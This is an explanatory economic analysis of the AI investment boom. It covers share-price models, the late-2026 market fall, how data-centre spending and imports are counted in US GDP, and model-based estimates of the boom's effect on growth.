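Pástor and Veronesi mainly argue that a new technology's success can lower share prices by changing the risk investors face. While the technology is small, its failure would hurt few people, and investors can spread the risk by owning many other things. If it succeeds, the whole economy comes to depend on it. Investors can no longer diversify the risk away, so they demand a higher return. For example, if good news raises expected growth from 4 to 5 percent but success also raises the required return from 8 to 10 percent, the price falls from 25 times the dividend to 20, even though the technology has done better than expected.

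Their account assumes that investors learn sensibly from the evidence and that nobody knows in advance whether the technology will be widely adopted. It also depends on hindsight. Historians study the technologies that transformed the economy, whose risk spread to everybody, so the rise and fall in share prices looks inevitable afterwards.

Some recent evidence fits the idea that the whole economy now depends on AI, such as the closer link between data-centre landlords' shares and the rest of the market. But on November 20, the worst day of the autumn, most shares outside technology rose. If investors had been selling because of that dependence, other shares should have fallen too. A simpler explanation is that investors expected lower profits at AI companies.

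Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, take a different approach. They ask how productive AI would have to be for the hyperscalers' spending to make sense. In their model, a company keeps adding capital K until the last dollar just covers its cost:

α × (z / K)^(1 − α) = r + δ

The left side is what one more dollar of capital produces each year. It depends on the AI sector's productivity, z, and on α, the share of output that goes to capital. The right side is the required return plus δ, the rate at which equipment wears out. If the right side stays the same, z and capital, K, must rise together. The roughly $1.1 trillion that they expect the five hyperscalers to invest in 2027 is justified only if productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of about 2.7.

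That jump alone would add 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. The model allows for two more jumps of the same size, each with a 50 percent chance. If both happen, the extra growth reaches 58 points according to the paper's abstract, or about 40 according to its introduction. Share prices also imply a chance of about 4 percent a year of another jump after 2030. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points in ten years.

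These numbers are useful as a list of what has to go right, but they can't show that the shares are fairly priced. The calculation assumes that managers correctly expect their last dollar of investment to break even. If they are overbuilding because they fear falling behind a rival, we can't infer productivity from their spending. The 4 percent figure comes from share prices, so using it to defend those prices would be circular.

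Faster growth wouldn't automatically justify higher share prices either. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the uncertainty around AI raises the extra return investors demand on shares by about 3 percentage points, and the interest rate on safe assets rises by half a point. So a company's expected growth would have to rise by 3.5 points just to keep its share price unchanged.

### Seven companies and the rest

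Furman's seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of all listed US companies since ChatGPT's launch. Together with his growth figures, this means their share of the market rose from roughly a seventh to a quarter. If they now lost 30 percent of their value and all other share prices stayed the same, the whole market would fall by 7.5 percent.

Most large indexes weight each company by its market value, so a few very large companies can hide how the rest are doing. In this invented index of seven companies, six share prices fall and the index still rises.

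| | Value before ($ billion) | Change | Value after ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One giant | 400 | +20% | 480 |
| Six others, at 100 each | 600 | −5% | 570 |
| Index | 1,000 | +5% | 1,050 |

The simple average of the seven changes is a loss of 1.4 percent. On October 6, when the S&P 500 set its record, Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of UBS warned that the rally had narrowed, even though most parts of the market rose that day.

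Falls in a few large AI stocks can also pull down the whole index. On the morning of December 4, the S&P 500 was down 1.2 percent while most American shares were rising, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). An index fund therefore protects savers less from an AI crash than they might expect from its hundreds of holdings. But concentration isn't in itself evidence of a bubble, because a few companies can dominate the market by earning most of the new profit.

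### The fall of late 2026

The table gives closing levels for the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq composite, an index with more technology companies. Changes are measured from October 6.

| Date | S&P 500 | Change | Nasdaq composite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | 7,818.93 | – | 27,599.79 | – |
| October 20 | 7,712.57 | −1.4% | 26,424.82 | −4.3% |
| November 20 | 6,910.39 | −11.6% | 22,617.73 | −18.1% |
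| November 23 | 7,237.17 | −7.4% | 24,089.56 | −12.7% |
| November 25 | 7,182.78 | −8.1% | 23,585.80 | −14.5% |
| November 27 | 7,298.34 | −6.7% | 24,129.50 | −12.6% |
| December 3 | 7,405.98 | −5.3% | 24,773.02 | −10.2% |
| December 4 | 7,297.07 | −6.7% | 24,186.78 | −12.4% |

Early in the decline, on October 14, the S&P 500 had its worst day since July and its fifth loss in six days after a report of rising inflation, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). A week later, investors were moving money out of AI shares and into steadier companies, according to a strategist quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed on upbeat earnings* (2026). Health care and property shares rose that day, which doesn't look like a general panic.

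November was much worse. Candidates who wanted to restrict data centres did well in the midterm elections, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. On November 20 the S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent, its seventh daily loss in a row. That left it more than 10 percent below its high, which investors call a correction. Nvidia fell 13.8 percent that day, and three other chip companies, AMD, Broadcom and Micron, fell between 12 and 14 percent. Share indexes in Japan and South Korea fell by more than 5 percent. The French bank BNP Paribas saw "panic selling" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*).

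The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell more than 20 percent below its peak during trading that day. A 20 percent fall is the usual definition of a bear market, but most people count only closing prices, and the index closed slightly less than 20 percent below its peak, according to Lange (2026) in *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025*.

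On Monday, November 23, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. Nvidia's shares rose 31 percent and the S&P 500 rose 4.7 percent, recovering over a third of its loss since October. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher* (2026) gives the closing levels. Nvidia fell nearly 6 percent the next day. Early on Wednesday the Nasdaq 100 was again around 25,100, about 20 percent below its peak, according to the German market report *Nasdaq 100* (2026). Stocks recovered most of Wednesday's losses by the close, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

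Investors looking for bargains returned after Thanksgiving, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). By the end of November the S&P 500 was only about 6 percent below its record. On December 4, news of OpenAI's flat revenue and a report that Nvidia would miss a deadline for filing its accounts set off another sell-off. Nvidia fell 7.8 percent, but the S&P 500 ended the week almost unchanged.

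The Associated Press's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) lists high interest rates among the causes of the fall, along with the elections and doubts about AI profits. Interest rates can't explain much of it. The ten-year government bond yield dropped from about 5.3 percent on October 6 to 4.93 percent on November 20, which should have pushed share prices up. Investors must have expected less growth or wanted more reward for risk. A small change would have been enough, because a share priced at 25 times its dividend falls 11.6 percent if the gap between the return investors require and the dividend growth they expect widens from 4 percentage points to about 4.5.

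Baker thinks a bubble was deflating. By November 20, Oracle's shares had fallen 48 percent since the start of the year, those of the neocloud CoreWeave 45 percent and Nvidia's 33 percent. Oracle and CoreWeave depend heavily on borrowed money, so their losses fit a bubble concentrated in the weaker companies. Nvidia's fall is harder to explain this way. The company had its own troubles, including a US investigation into advanced chips that ended up in China, and its shares jumped as soon as Huang returned.

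Hyperscalers' shares also fell in the week to November 20, Alphabet's by 10 percent and Meta's by 13 percent. Baker had thought these companies might escape serious harm, because cancelling wasteful data centres would save them money. Investors seem to have marked down the businesses that the data centres were meant to serve as well as the data centres themselves.

### Profits that were still rising

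A common defence of AI shares is that profits and profit forecasts kept rising while prices fell. In Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026), Allianz strategist Maximilian Bong-Maurer blamed sentiment "rather than a deterioration in fundamentals". Company results gave him some support. Chittum notes that Nvidia beat expectations in November but its shares still fell. Analog Devices, another chip company, also reported better results than expected, and its shares fell 17 percent in a day.

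The fall in AI share prices between October and late November does not prove that there was a bubble. If profits hold up, the shares were simply cheaper in late November, and the investors who sold may have made a mistake.

Analysts' forecasts are a weaker answer to the claim that October's prices were too high, because they mostly cover the next year or two, which account for very little of a share's value. If investors require a return of 8 percent and expect dividend growth of 5 percent a year, the first two annual dividends account for about 5.5 percent of the price. Raising only those two by a tenth makes the share worth about half a percent more. If investors became slightly less confident about the 2030s, the resulting fall in the share's value would easily outweigh that gain.

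Analysts also tend to change their forecasts late. In 2000, they kept raising profit forecasts for American companies for months after share prices peaked. Today, chipmakers' profits come from the hyperscalers' spending, so an analyst who expects Nvidia to earn more next year is mostly predicting that its customers will keep building. If the hyperscalers cut their plans for 2027, analysts would lower their forecasts for Nvidia within weeks, and 23 times profit would look expensive in hindsight.

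Unlike most of November's bad news, OpenAI's missed revenue target concerned what customers pay for AI, but investors disagreed widely about what it meant. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 on November 24. On December 4 they reached their highest level since the company's debut, then fell nearly 7 percent that morning.

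## How data-centre spending is counted in GDP

The US economy looked strong while AI shares were falling. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, published *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) on November 25, five days after the worst trading day of the autumn. It raised the estimate of third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent. Some commentators have credited AI with nearly all of America's recent growth, while others have used the same statistics to argue that AI added nothing. They disagree mostly because they treat imports differently.

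### One purchase

One way to measure GDP is to add up spending on what the country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. The first four include many things made abroad, and subtracting imports takes them out again. When a company buys a foreign server for an American data centre, investment and imports rise by the same amount, so US GDP doesn't change.

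Suppose a company spends $100 on servers, 90 percent of them imported, and $50 on construction, of which 10 percent is imported materials.

| | Investment ($) | Imports ($) | Added to GDP ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Construction | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Together | 150 | 95 | 55 |

Construction accounts for a third of the spending but more than four-fifths of the contribution to GDP. With the same import shares, Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus would add about $2.9 billion to GDP. The true import content of AI investment is uncertain, and the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* calls it "an open and important question".

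Storing imported servers for a few months before installing them doesn't change GDP. If they arrive in September and the company installs them in December, they count as inventories in the third quarter and as equipment in the fourth. Inventories are part of investment, so they offset the imports in the third quarter.

### Where AI appears in the accounts

The parts of a data centre fall into several official categories, and the services it sells fall into others.

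| What someone buys | Where it appears in GDP |
|---|---|
| Servers and the chips in them | Investment, as information processing equipment |
| The data-centre building | Investment, as structures |
| Transformers and gas turbines | Investment, as industrial equipment |
| Software, or computing to train a new model | Investment, as intellectual property |
| A consumer's chatbot subscription | Consumption |
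| A government department's cloud computing | Government spending |
| A foreign company's use of an American data centre | Exports |
| An American company's chatbot subscriptions | Not directly, because it is a cost of producing something else |

None of these categories covers only AI. Information processing equipment includes office laptops, and software includes payroll systems. DBnomics' *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* reproduces the nearest official grouping, which combines computers, software and communications and lists their imports and exports. Carpinelli and colleagues note that investment in software is roughly three times that in computer hardware. Counting all of this investment as AI therefore includes a great deal that companies would have bought anyway.

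The official figures could also miss some AI activity. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may misclassify GPU servers as parts used up in production, or struggle to measure prices when each generation of chips is much faster than the last. American engineers design Nvidia's chips, but factories in Asia make most of them. If statisticians don't fully record the American design work as an export, subtracting the whole price of an imported chip from GDP also removes some American output. Nvidia's profit is running at about $260 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of US GDP, so even a partial error could matter.

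Gross domestic income adds up wages, profits and other earnings instead of spending, so it should still include profits missing from the spending figures. BEA found that it grew by 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as GDP, which suggests that any error in that quarter's GDP growth was small.

Prices matter because GDP growth is adjusted for inflation. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) reports that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. A company that spends 20 percent more on servers while prices rise 13 percent gets only about 6 percent more equipment, and only that 6 percent counts as growth. BEA's software price estimates also changed the latest growth figure. Software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new price data (*US revises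 third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc*, IANS, 2026).

### Why shares of growth mislead

A category's contribution to growth is the number of percentage points it adds to, or takes from, the growth rate of GDP. It is roughly:

Contribution = share of GDP × growth rate of the category

Furman estimates that spending on data centres and the equipment in them is about 2.5 percent of GDP. If that spending grew by 40 percent in a year, it would add 1 percentage point to growth before subtracting imports. If it then stayed at its new level, it would add nothing the year after. The boom can therefore stop contributing to growth while companies are still spending record sums. Goldman Sachs's global economists think its largest effect on growth is already behind it, writing in October, "We are passing the peak impulse from the AI boom" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’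 housing market*).

Commentators often turn a contribution into a share by dividing it by total growth. But some contributions are negative, so the positive ones can add up to far more than 100 percent. Here is an invented quarter:

| | Contribution (points) | "Share of growth" |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment | +0.9 | 90% |
| Consumers | +1.5 | 150% |
| Trade | −1.4 | −140% |
| Total growth | 1.0 | 100% |

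A journalist could truthfully report that AI supplied 90 percent of growth, or that consumers supplied 150 percent. If $9 of every $10 of that AI investment went on imports, AI equipment would account for 0.8 of the 1.4 points that trade subtracted from growth, and AI's contribution after imports would be only 0.1 points. Shares of growth also become very large when growth is close to zero, even if AI's contribution in points has not changed.

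### Furman's 92 percent

Furman made the best-known claim of this kind in September 2025. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that investment in information processing equipment and software was only 4 percent of GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth. Excluding those categories, GDP grew at an annual rate of just 0.1 percent. Furman added at the time that growth would probably have been higher than that without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. Many people who repeated the number left out this caveat.

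Later data reduce the share of growth from Furman's 92 percent to two-thirds. According to the figures available at the time, the economy shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8 percent in the second, an average of about 1.6 percent. Furman's 92 percent implies that the two technology categories added nearly 1.5 percentage points. The official investment figures as of January 2026 show that they added just over 1 point.

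BEA has since revised its estimates of overall growth. The economy grew by 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 4 percent in the second, according to the chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. If the technology figures stayed the same, technology would now account for about half of growth.

None of these shares subtracts imports. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtracted imports of computers and related products from investment in information processing equipment and software. Computer imports grew at an annual rate of 236 percent in the first quarter of 2025. In the first nine months of the year, server imports, mostly from Mexico and Vietnam, were almost double those of the same period in 2024.

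After this adjustment, technology investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. The paper puts this at around 20 percent of growth over the nine months, while its rounded quarterly figures give closer to 15 percent, but either share is large for such a small part of the economy.

The first-quarter figure is probably too low. Importers were stocking up before new tariffs, so some of the computers that Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted as imports were still in warehouses and did not yet count as equipment. Total imports took 4.70 percentage points off growth in the first quarter of 2025 and added 5.03 in the second, according to BEA's *2025Q3 (Initial Estimate) Comparisons* (2025). Because imports can swing this much, an average over several quarters is more informative than the figure for any single quarter.

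Carpinelli and colleagues also conclude that AI had not replaced consumers as the main source of growth. Consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same three quarters. But this comparison somewhat favours consumer spending, because they subtracted imports from technology investment and not from consumer spending, which includes many imported cars, clothes and phones. With imports left in for both, technology investment and consumer spending contributed about equally in the first half of the year. Consumer spending contributed far more in the third quarter under either method.

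### The turn of the year

AI's apparent importance changed even more in the next two quarters. The table shows approximately how much equipment and software contributed to GDP growth before subtracting imports. The figures are based on *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Private Fixed Investment* and the matching series for software, both from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. These series measure contributions to the growth of private fixed investment, which is about 17.5 percent of GDP, so their values are multiplied by 0.175. The last column is an official measure of computer sales after subtracting imports, from FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*.

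| Quarter | Growth, earlier estimate (%) | Growth, latest estimate (%) | Information processing equipment (points) | Software (points) | Computers after imports (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | – |
| Q2 2025 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Q3 2025 | 4.3 | – | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.31 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | – | −0.09 |

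In the fourth quarter of 2025, equipment and software together added about 0.8 percentage points to GDP growth before subtracting imports. In March, BEA (2026) estimated growth in that quarter at 0.7 percent, which put technology's share at nearly 120 percent. BEA (2026) cut its estimate to 0.5 percent in April, and the latest figure is 0.2 percent. With technology investment unchanged, these revisions would raise the share to about 165 percent and then to over 400 percent.

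Growth was so low partly because of a federal government shutdown, which BEA estimates took about 1 percentage point off it. Without the shutdown, the economy would have grown by about 1.2 percent on the latest figures, and the same technology spending would have been about 70 percent of that growth. This share is a poor guide to how much the economy depends on AI, because the shutdown alone could raise it from about 70 percent to 400 percent.

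Growth recovered in the first quarter of 2026. Equipment alone added about 0.8 points, or about 40 percent of the 2.1 percent growth that BEA estimated in June. In September, an annual update that revised data back to 2021 raised the growth estimate to 2.5 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). That lowers equipment's share to about a third. Imports of all kinds subtracted 2.62 points from growth in the quarter's first estimate, according to BEA's *2026Q1 (Advance Estimate) Comparisons* (2026).

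Computer sales after imports made a negative contribution in both quarters. This may be partly because the measure leaves out inventories, so an imported computer counts only as an import until it is sold. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI hardware alone was holding up the economy. The contribution turned positive again in the second quarter of 2026, at 0.37 points.

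### "Basically zero"

In contrast to the headlines about 92 percent, Goldman Sachs's economists said AI investment had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025, because so much of the money was spent on imported equipment.

Official data suggest that hardware spending adds much less to GDP growth once imports are subtracted. Before subtracting imports, information processing equipment added 0.37 percentage points to growth in 2025, up from 0.09 in 2024, according to FRED's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product*. After subtracting imports, computers added an average of only about 0.1 percentage points over the last three quarters of 2025.

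Software's contribution is harder to dismiss, because it added about 0.3 percentage points a quarter to GDP growth on average in 2025 and American companies produce most of the software they use. Carpinelli and colleagues found a clearly positive contribution mainly because they included software. Some of that software is AI, and Carollo and colleagues find that AI labs already produce a noticeable part of the software industry's output, but nobody knows how much of the increase the labs account for. Including buildings probably doesn't change the result much. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn compares computer investment with computer imports and finds that adding data-centre construction through 2025 would not change the overall picture.

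A reasonable range for AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 is from about zero, if only hardware counts, to about 0.4 percentage points, if all software counts too. Goldman's estimate of "basically zero" was much closer than claims that AI accounted for nearly all growth. But that estimate covers only investment, not spending by people whose AI shares have gone up. It also doesn't show how the economy would have grown without the boom, which requires a model of what else people and companies would have done.

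### The third quarter of 2026

AI was only one reason growth was strong in the third quarter of 2026. Lichtenberg reports that in the first estimate, which put growth at 3.4 percent, inventories added 1.6 percentage points and trade subtracted 3.3. Spending on information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, and spending on industrial equipment at 24.7 percent. James Hamilton, who writes the Econbrowser blog with Chinn, thought AI investment had contributed a lot to growth, but less after subtracting imports. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), he attributes most of the improvement over the previous quarter to inventories.

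When BEA raised its growth estimate to 4.3 percent, Chinn again compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers, computer parts and semiconductors. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), he shows that the revisions raised both figures but left them about equal. By this measure, AI investment added roughly nothing to growth in one of the strongest quarters of the boom.

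The comparison overstates AI's contribution by including software that has nothing to do with AI, and understates it by leaving out buildings, power equipment and inventories. Inventories may matter a good deal, because importers had a reason to buy early. A 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products, such as the wafers used to make chips, was due to start on December 4, and analysts at the Russian firm Euler told Kommersant (2026) that it had encouraged imports. If some of the chips were still in warehouses at the end of September, Chinn subtracted them as imports without counting them as investment.

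BEA's methods add to the uncertainty. According to Lichtenberg, the agency based its first estimate of investment in information processing equipment mainly on import data. If those data are wrong, investment and imports will be wrong by similar amounts. The errors will largely cancel out in total GDP, but not in headlines about how much AI investment added to GDP before imports are subtracted.

An imported server that adds $100 to imports also adds $100 to investment or inventories, so it can't reduce GDP. Euler's analysts calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off third-quarter growth, and Kommersant concluded that AI investment was holding the American economy back. That conclusion subtracts the imports without counting the investment. Furman's 92 percent figure has the opposite error, since it doesn't subtract the imports.

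Chinn's comparison suggests that computer and software investment added about 1.5 points to growth, about the same amount that Euler's calculation subtracts for imports. If so, AI supplied a third of growth before subtracting imports and almost none afterwards. This is only approximate, because the two calculations don't cover exactly the same goods.

### What the finished data centres could add

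Data centres can add more to GDP once they open, because most of the value of running one in the United States stays there. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated this contribution using a rack of 72 GPUs, which costs about $4.5 million including its share of the building and power equipment. At the cloud companies' published prices, the rack would rent for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and cost only about $0.2 million a year to run. A fully rented rack would therefore pay for itself within about a year. If most of its services went to final users, each year's sales could add about as much to GDP as the capacity cost to build.

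The rents in this calculation are probably too high. They come to $10 to $16 per GPU-hour, at least four times the $2.39 that the campus in the earlier example needs to break even, and large customers usually negotiate discounts. Cloud revenue since then also points to a smaller effect. By the third quarter of 2026, the three largest clouds had added $157 billion a year in revenue. Even if all of it came from AI, it would be less than half of their parent companies' capex in 2025. Some of that capex went on equipment that was for the companies' own use or not yet running, but a one-year payback still looks optimistic for the industry as a whole.

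How much of the revenue reaches GDP also depends on whether the customers are consumers or businesses. A consumer's $20 subscription adds $20 to consumption. If a law firm pays $100 for AI and charges its clients the same fees as before, the AI company's output rises by $100, but the law firm's contribution to GDP falls by $100 because its costs have gone up. GDP rises only if AI helps the firm do more work or frees its staff to produce something elsewhere. Carpinelli and colleagues assumed that most AI services went to final users, because other industries had barely adopted AI, but they had no data on the split. That assumption is probably weaker now that Anthropic has thousands of large business customers.

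Training new models counts as investment in research, whoever pays for it. When a lab spends its investors' money on computing to train a model, GDP rises immediately, even if the model never makes a profit. Sales to foreigners also count in full, but they were still modest in 2025. Exports of computer services, which include cloud computing, ran at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter, up 11 percent from a year earlier.

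Industry data give some support to the idea that AI services are already adding to GDP. Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up each industry's value added, which is its output minus what it buys from other companies, instead of adding up spending. This method counts sales of services as well as equipment manufacturing, and it excludes imports. Carpinelli and colleagues found that computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design together added about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second. That was about 40 percent of growth in the first half of the year, more than their estimate based on investment. But these industries also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

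GDP also does not subtract the wear on equipment, which is why it is called "gross". If the 1 GW campus sold only to final users, all of the $8.8 billion a year it needs from them would count toward GDP, although a little over $6 billion would only replace the original investment. Most of that $6 billion would be spent on new chips, and unless more of them are made in America by then, most of the money would go abroad again.

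## What US growth would have been without the boom

Even after subtracting imports, the national accounts can't show how the US economy would have performed if nobody had built the data centres. That takes a counterfactual estimate, which includes what workers, lenders and the Federal Reserve would have done instead.

### Why subtraction isn't enough

Without the boom, many of the electricians and other installers who worked on data centres in 2026 would probably have worked on houses, offices and factories instead. Subtracting data centres from GDP leaves out what they would have produced there. Employers in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, complained to Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, that they couldn't hire anyone to install heating and air conditioning because "data centers are absorbing all the people", according to Axios.

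Without the boom, lenders who bought the hyperscalers' bonds would have lent to other borrowers, probably at lower rates. The Fed would also have had less reason to keep rates up. As Axios explains, heavy investment tends to push up the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither boosts the economy nor holds it back. Many estimates of the neutral rate have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, but AI is only one possible reason. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) consider AI alongside news about government budgets and monetary policy in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*

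The boom displaces less other activity when more people would otherwise be out of work. Suppose a company pays American builders $100 million. If unemployment is 10 percent, many of those builders were probably out of work, and GDP rises by about $100 million, or more once they spend their wages. If everyone already has a job, the builders have to leave other projects, and GDP barely rises. The United States was much closer to the second case in 2026. Furman notes that the economy was already at what the Fed considers full employment, with inflation above its target.

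Subtraction can also understate the boom's contribution to growth, because it leaves out rising share prices, which encourage people to spend. Furman described errors in both directions in an interview transcribed in Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*. He said that without the boom, the country would have imported less and invested more in property, but consumers would have had less stock-market wealth to spend. When he published his 92 percent figure, he guessed that cheaper credit and electricity might have made up for about half of the lost growth, according to Fortune (2025).

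Many accounts subtract AI's contribution from GDP growth and go no further. An article the IMF (2026) published in March is typical: "Stripped of AI, GDP would have been markedly weaker." Slow Boring's *The AI boom is propping up the whole economy* accepts Furman's 92 percent but, despite its title, rejects the conclusion that growth would have been zero, because data centres use capital and resources that could have gone elsewhere.

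Companies bought plenty of computers before ChatGPT, so a better estimate compares the spending with its earlier trend. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, estimated that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percentage points larger than it would have been if the spending had followed its 2011–2022 trend. They counted data-centre and power construction, computing equipment, software and research. But this comparison can't show how lenders, workers and the Fed would have responded to weaker spending.

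### Furman's simulation

In November 2026 Furman tried to include those responses. He used FRB/US, a model of the American economy that the Fed's staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations, about 60 of them estimated from decades of data, and covers households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. Because the equations are linked, more construction in the model leads to more jobs and income, which raise spending and inflation. The Fed then raises interest rates, which discourages people from building houses.

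Furman added the boom to this model using four main assumptions:

- Spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction began to exceed its 2015–2022 trend in mid-2024. By the third quarter of 2026, the excess was 1.3 percent of GDP. This is only about half of all such spending, because the old trend accounts for the rest.
- Imports make up 75 percent of the extra spending. The share is close to 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and only about 10 percent for construction.
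- The Fed sets interest rates by a rule that responds gradually to inflation and to how hard the economy is running.
- People base their expectations on patterns in past data. They don't look at what AI can do and plan for a richer future.

A common version of the interest-rate rule has two steps:

Target rate = neutral rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + output gap

New rate = 0.85 × last quarter's rate + 0.15 × target rate

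The output gap is the percentage by which GDP is above or below the level that the economy can sustain. If a boom raises GDP by 0.6 percent and inflation doesn't change, the target for the Fed's interest rate rises by 0.6 percentage points. The Fed moves its rate 15 percent of the remaining distance to the target each quarter, so after a year the rate is about 0.3 points higher. That is enough to discourage some housebuilding but not to offset the boom.

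The table gives Furman's results compared with an economy that had no boom.

| Scenario | Effect on GDP (%) | Effect on unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Buildout alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Buildout and share-price boom, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Buildout alone levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45 | −0.25 |
| Buildout alone keeps growing by 0.5 percent of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7 | −0.35 |

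Imports explain nearly all of the difference between the 1.3 percent of GDP in extra spending and the 0.3 percent in extra output. The quarter of the spending that didn't go to imports equals about 0.33 percent of GDP, almost exactly the model's estimate of extra output. So the boost from builders spending their wages and the drag from higher interest rates must have roughly offset each other.

The result depends heavily on the import share. If imports were 60 percent of the extra spending, the part going to American producers would equal 0.52 percent of GDP. At 90 percent, it would equal 0.13 percent. Furman thinks the trade data may point to a share above 75 percent, so the buildout's effect could be smaller than he estimates.

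These are effects on the level of GDP, and they built up over more than two years. The combined 0.6 percent is worth about $200 billion a year, but it added less than 0.3 percentage points to average annual growth.

Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom's Impact*, recommends the exercise to anyone who wants a "general equilibrium" view, in which the different parts of the economy adjust to each other. Other economists distrust such models altogether. The Richmond Fed's *Computer Models at the Fed* traces the dispute to a split in the 1970s between academic researchers and economists in government and business. Robert Lucas, the best-known critic of that period, argued that equations fitted to the past can mislead because people change their behaviour when circumstances change.

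That objection is hard to dismiss in the case of AI. Users of the model can choose among assumptions about expectations, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *FRB/US Model*, and Furman's choice matters. If people expected AI to make them much richer, they would start spending some of that money now, which would push up both GDP and interest rates. If they expected a crash, they would save more. Furman's simulation includes neither response.

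### Running the boom backwards

In the FRB/US model, rises and falls have almost symmetrical effects. Furman found that if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. An economy that would otherwise have grown by 2 percent would still grow by about 1.5 percent in the first year, a slowdown that many people might not notice.

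Furman questions whether this is the correct prediction, calls the exercise "just one model, not the definitive truth", and says a full answer would need several methods. He also thinks the risk lies more in the stock market than in construction.

He has good reason to be cautious. Share prices that took years to rise can fall in weeks, as they did in November, and the equations were estimated mostly from ordinary years, with few panics. The simulated Fed also starts cutting interest rates when demand weakens, but the real Fed might hesitate if inflation were still above its target.

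Chinn reached a similar result by a simpler method in Econbrowser. When companies stop buying imported servers, investment and imports fall together. If the two have similar knock-on effects, the end of the buildout is "close to a wash" for GDP, and most of the damage comes from shareholders spending less. He didn't expect that drop in spending to make GDP shrink either. But he was unsure, because a disorderly fall in share prices would make people and companies less certain about the future and lead them to put off spending.

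### What shareholders spend

The wealth effect is the change in household spending caused by a change in the value of what households own. Nobody has to sell any shares for it to work. Someone whose retirement account has doubled may feel able to save less and take a better holiday. Bigot and Espic (2026), in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, add that richer households can borrow more easily and need smaller savings for emergencies. Economists usually express the effect in cents of extra spending a year for each extra dollar of wealth:

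Change in yearly spending = cents per dollar × change in wealth

The effect of rising share prices on consumer spending is hard to measure because investors look ahead. If they expect a strong economy next year, shares rise now and consumers spend more later, even if shareholders spend none of their gains.

Bigot and Espic, writing for the French central bank, used American data from 1990 to 2019 to fit an equation relating consumption growth to income, government benefits, credit, unemployment and share prices. They also included a tendency for consumption to return to its long-run relationship with income and wealth, counting the richest 20 percent of households by income separately from everyone else. They used the equation to explain 2025, when consumption rose 2.1 percent despite tariffs and inflation. Rising household wealth accounted for about half of the increase, close to its contribution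 just before the 2008 crisis. Chinn says the estimate is based on households spending about 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth.

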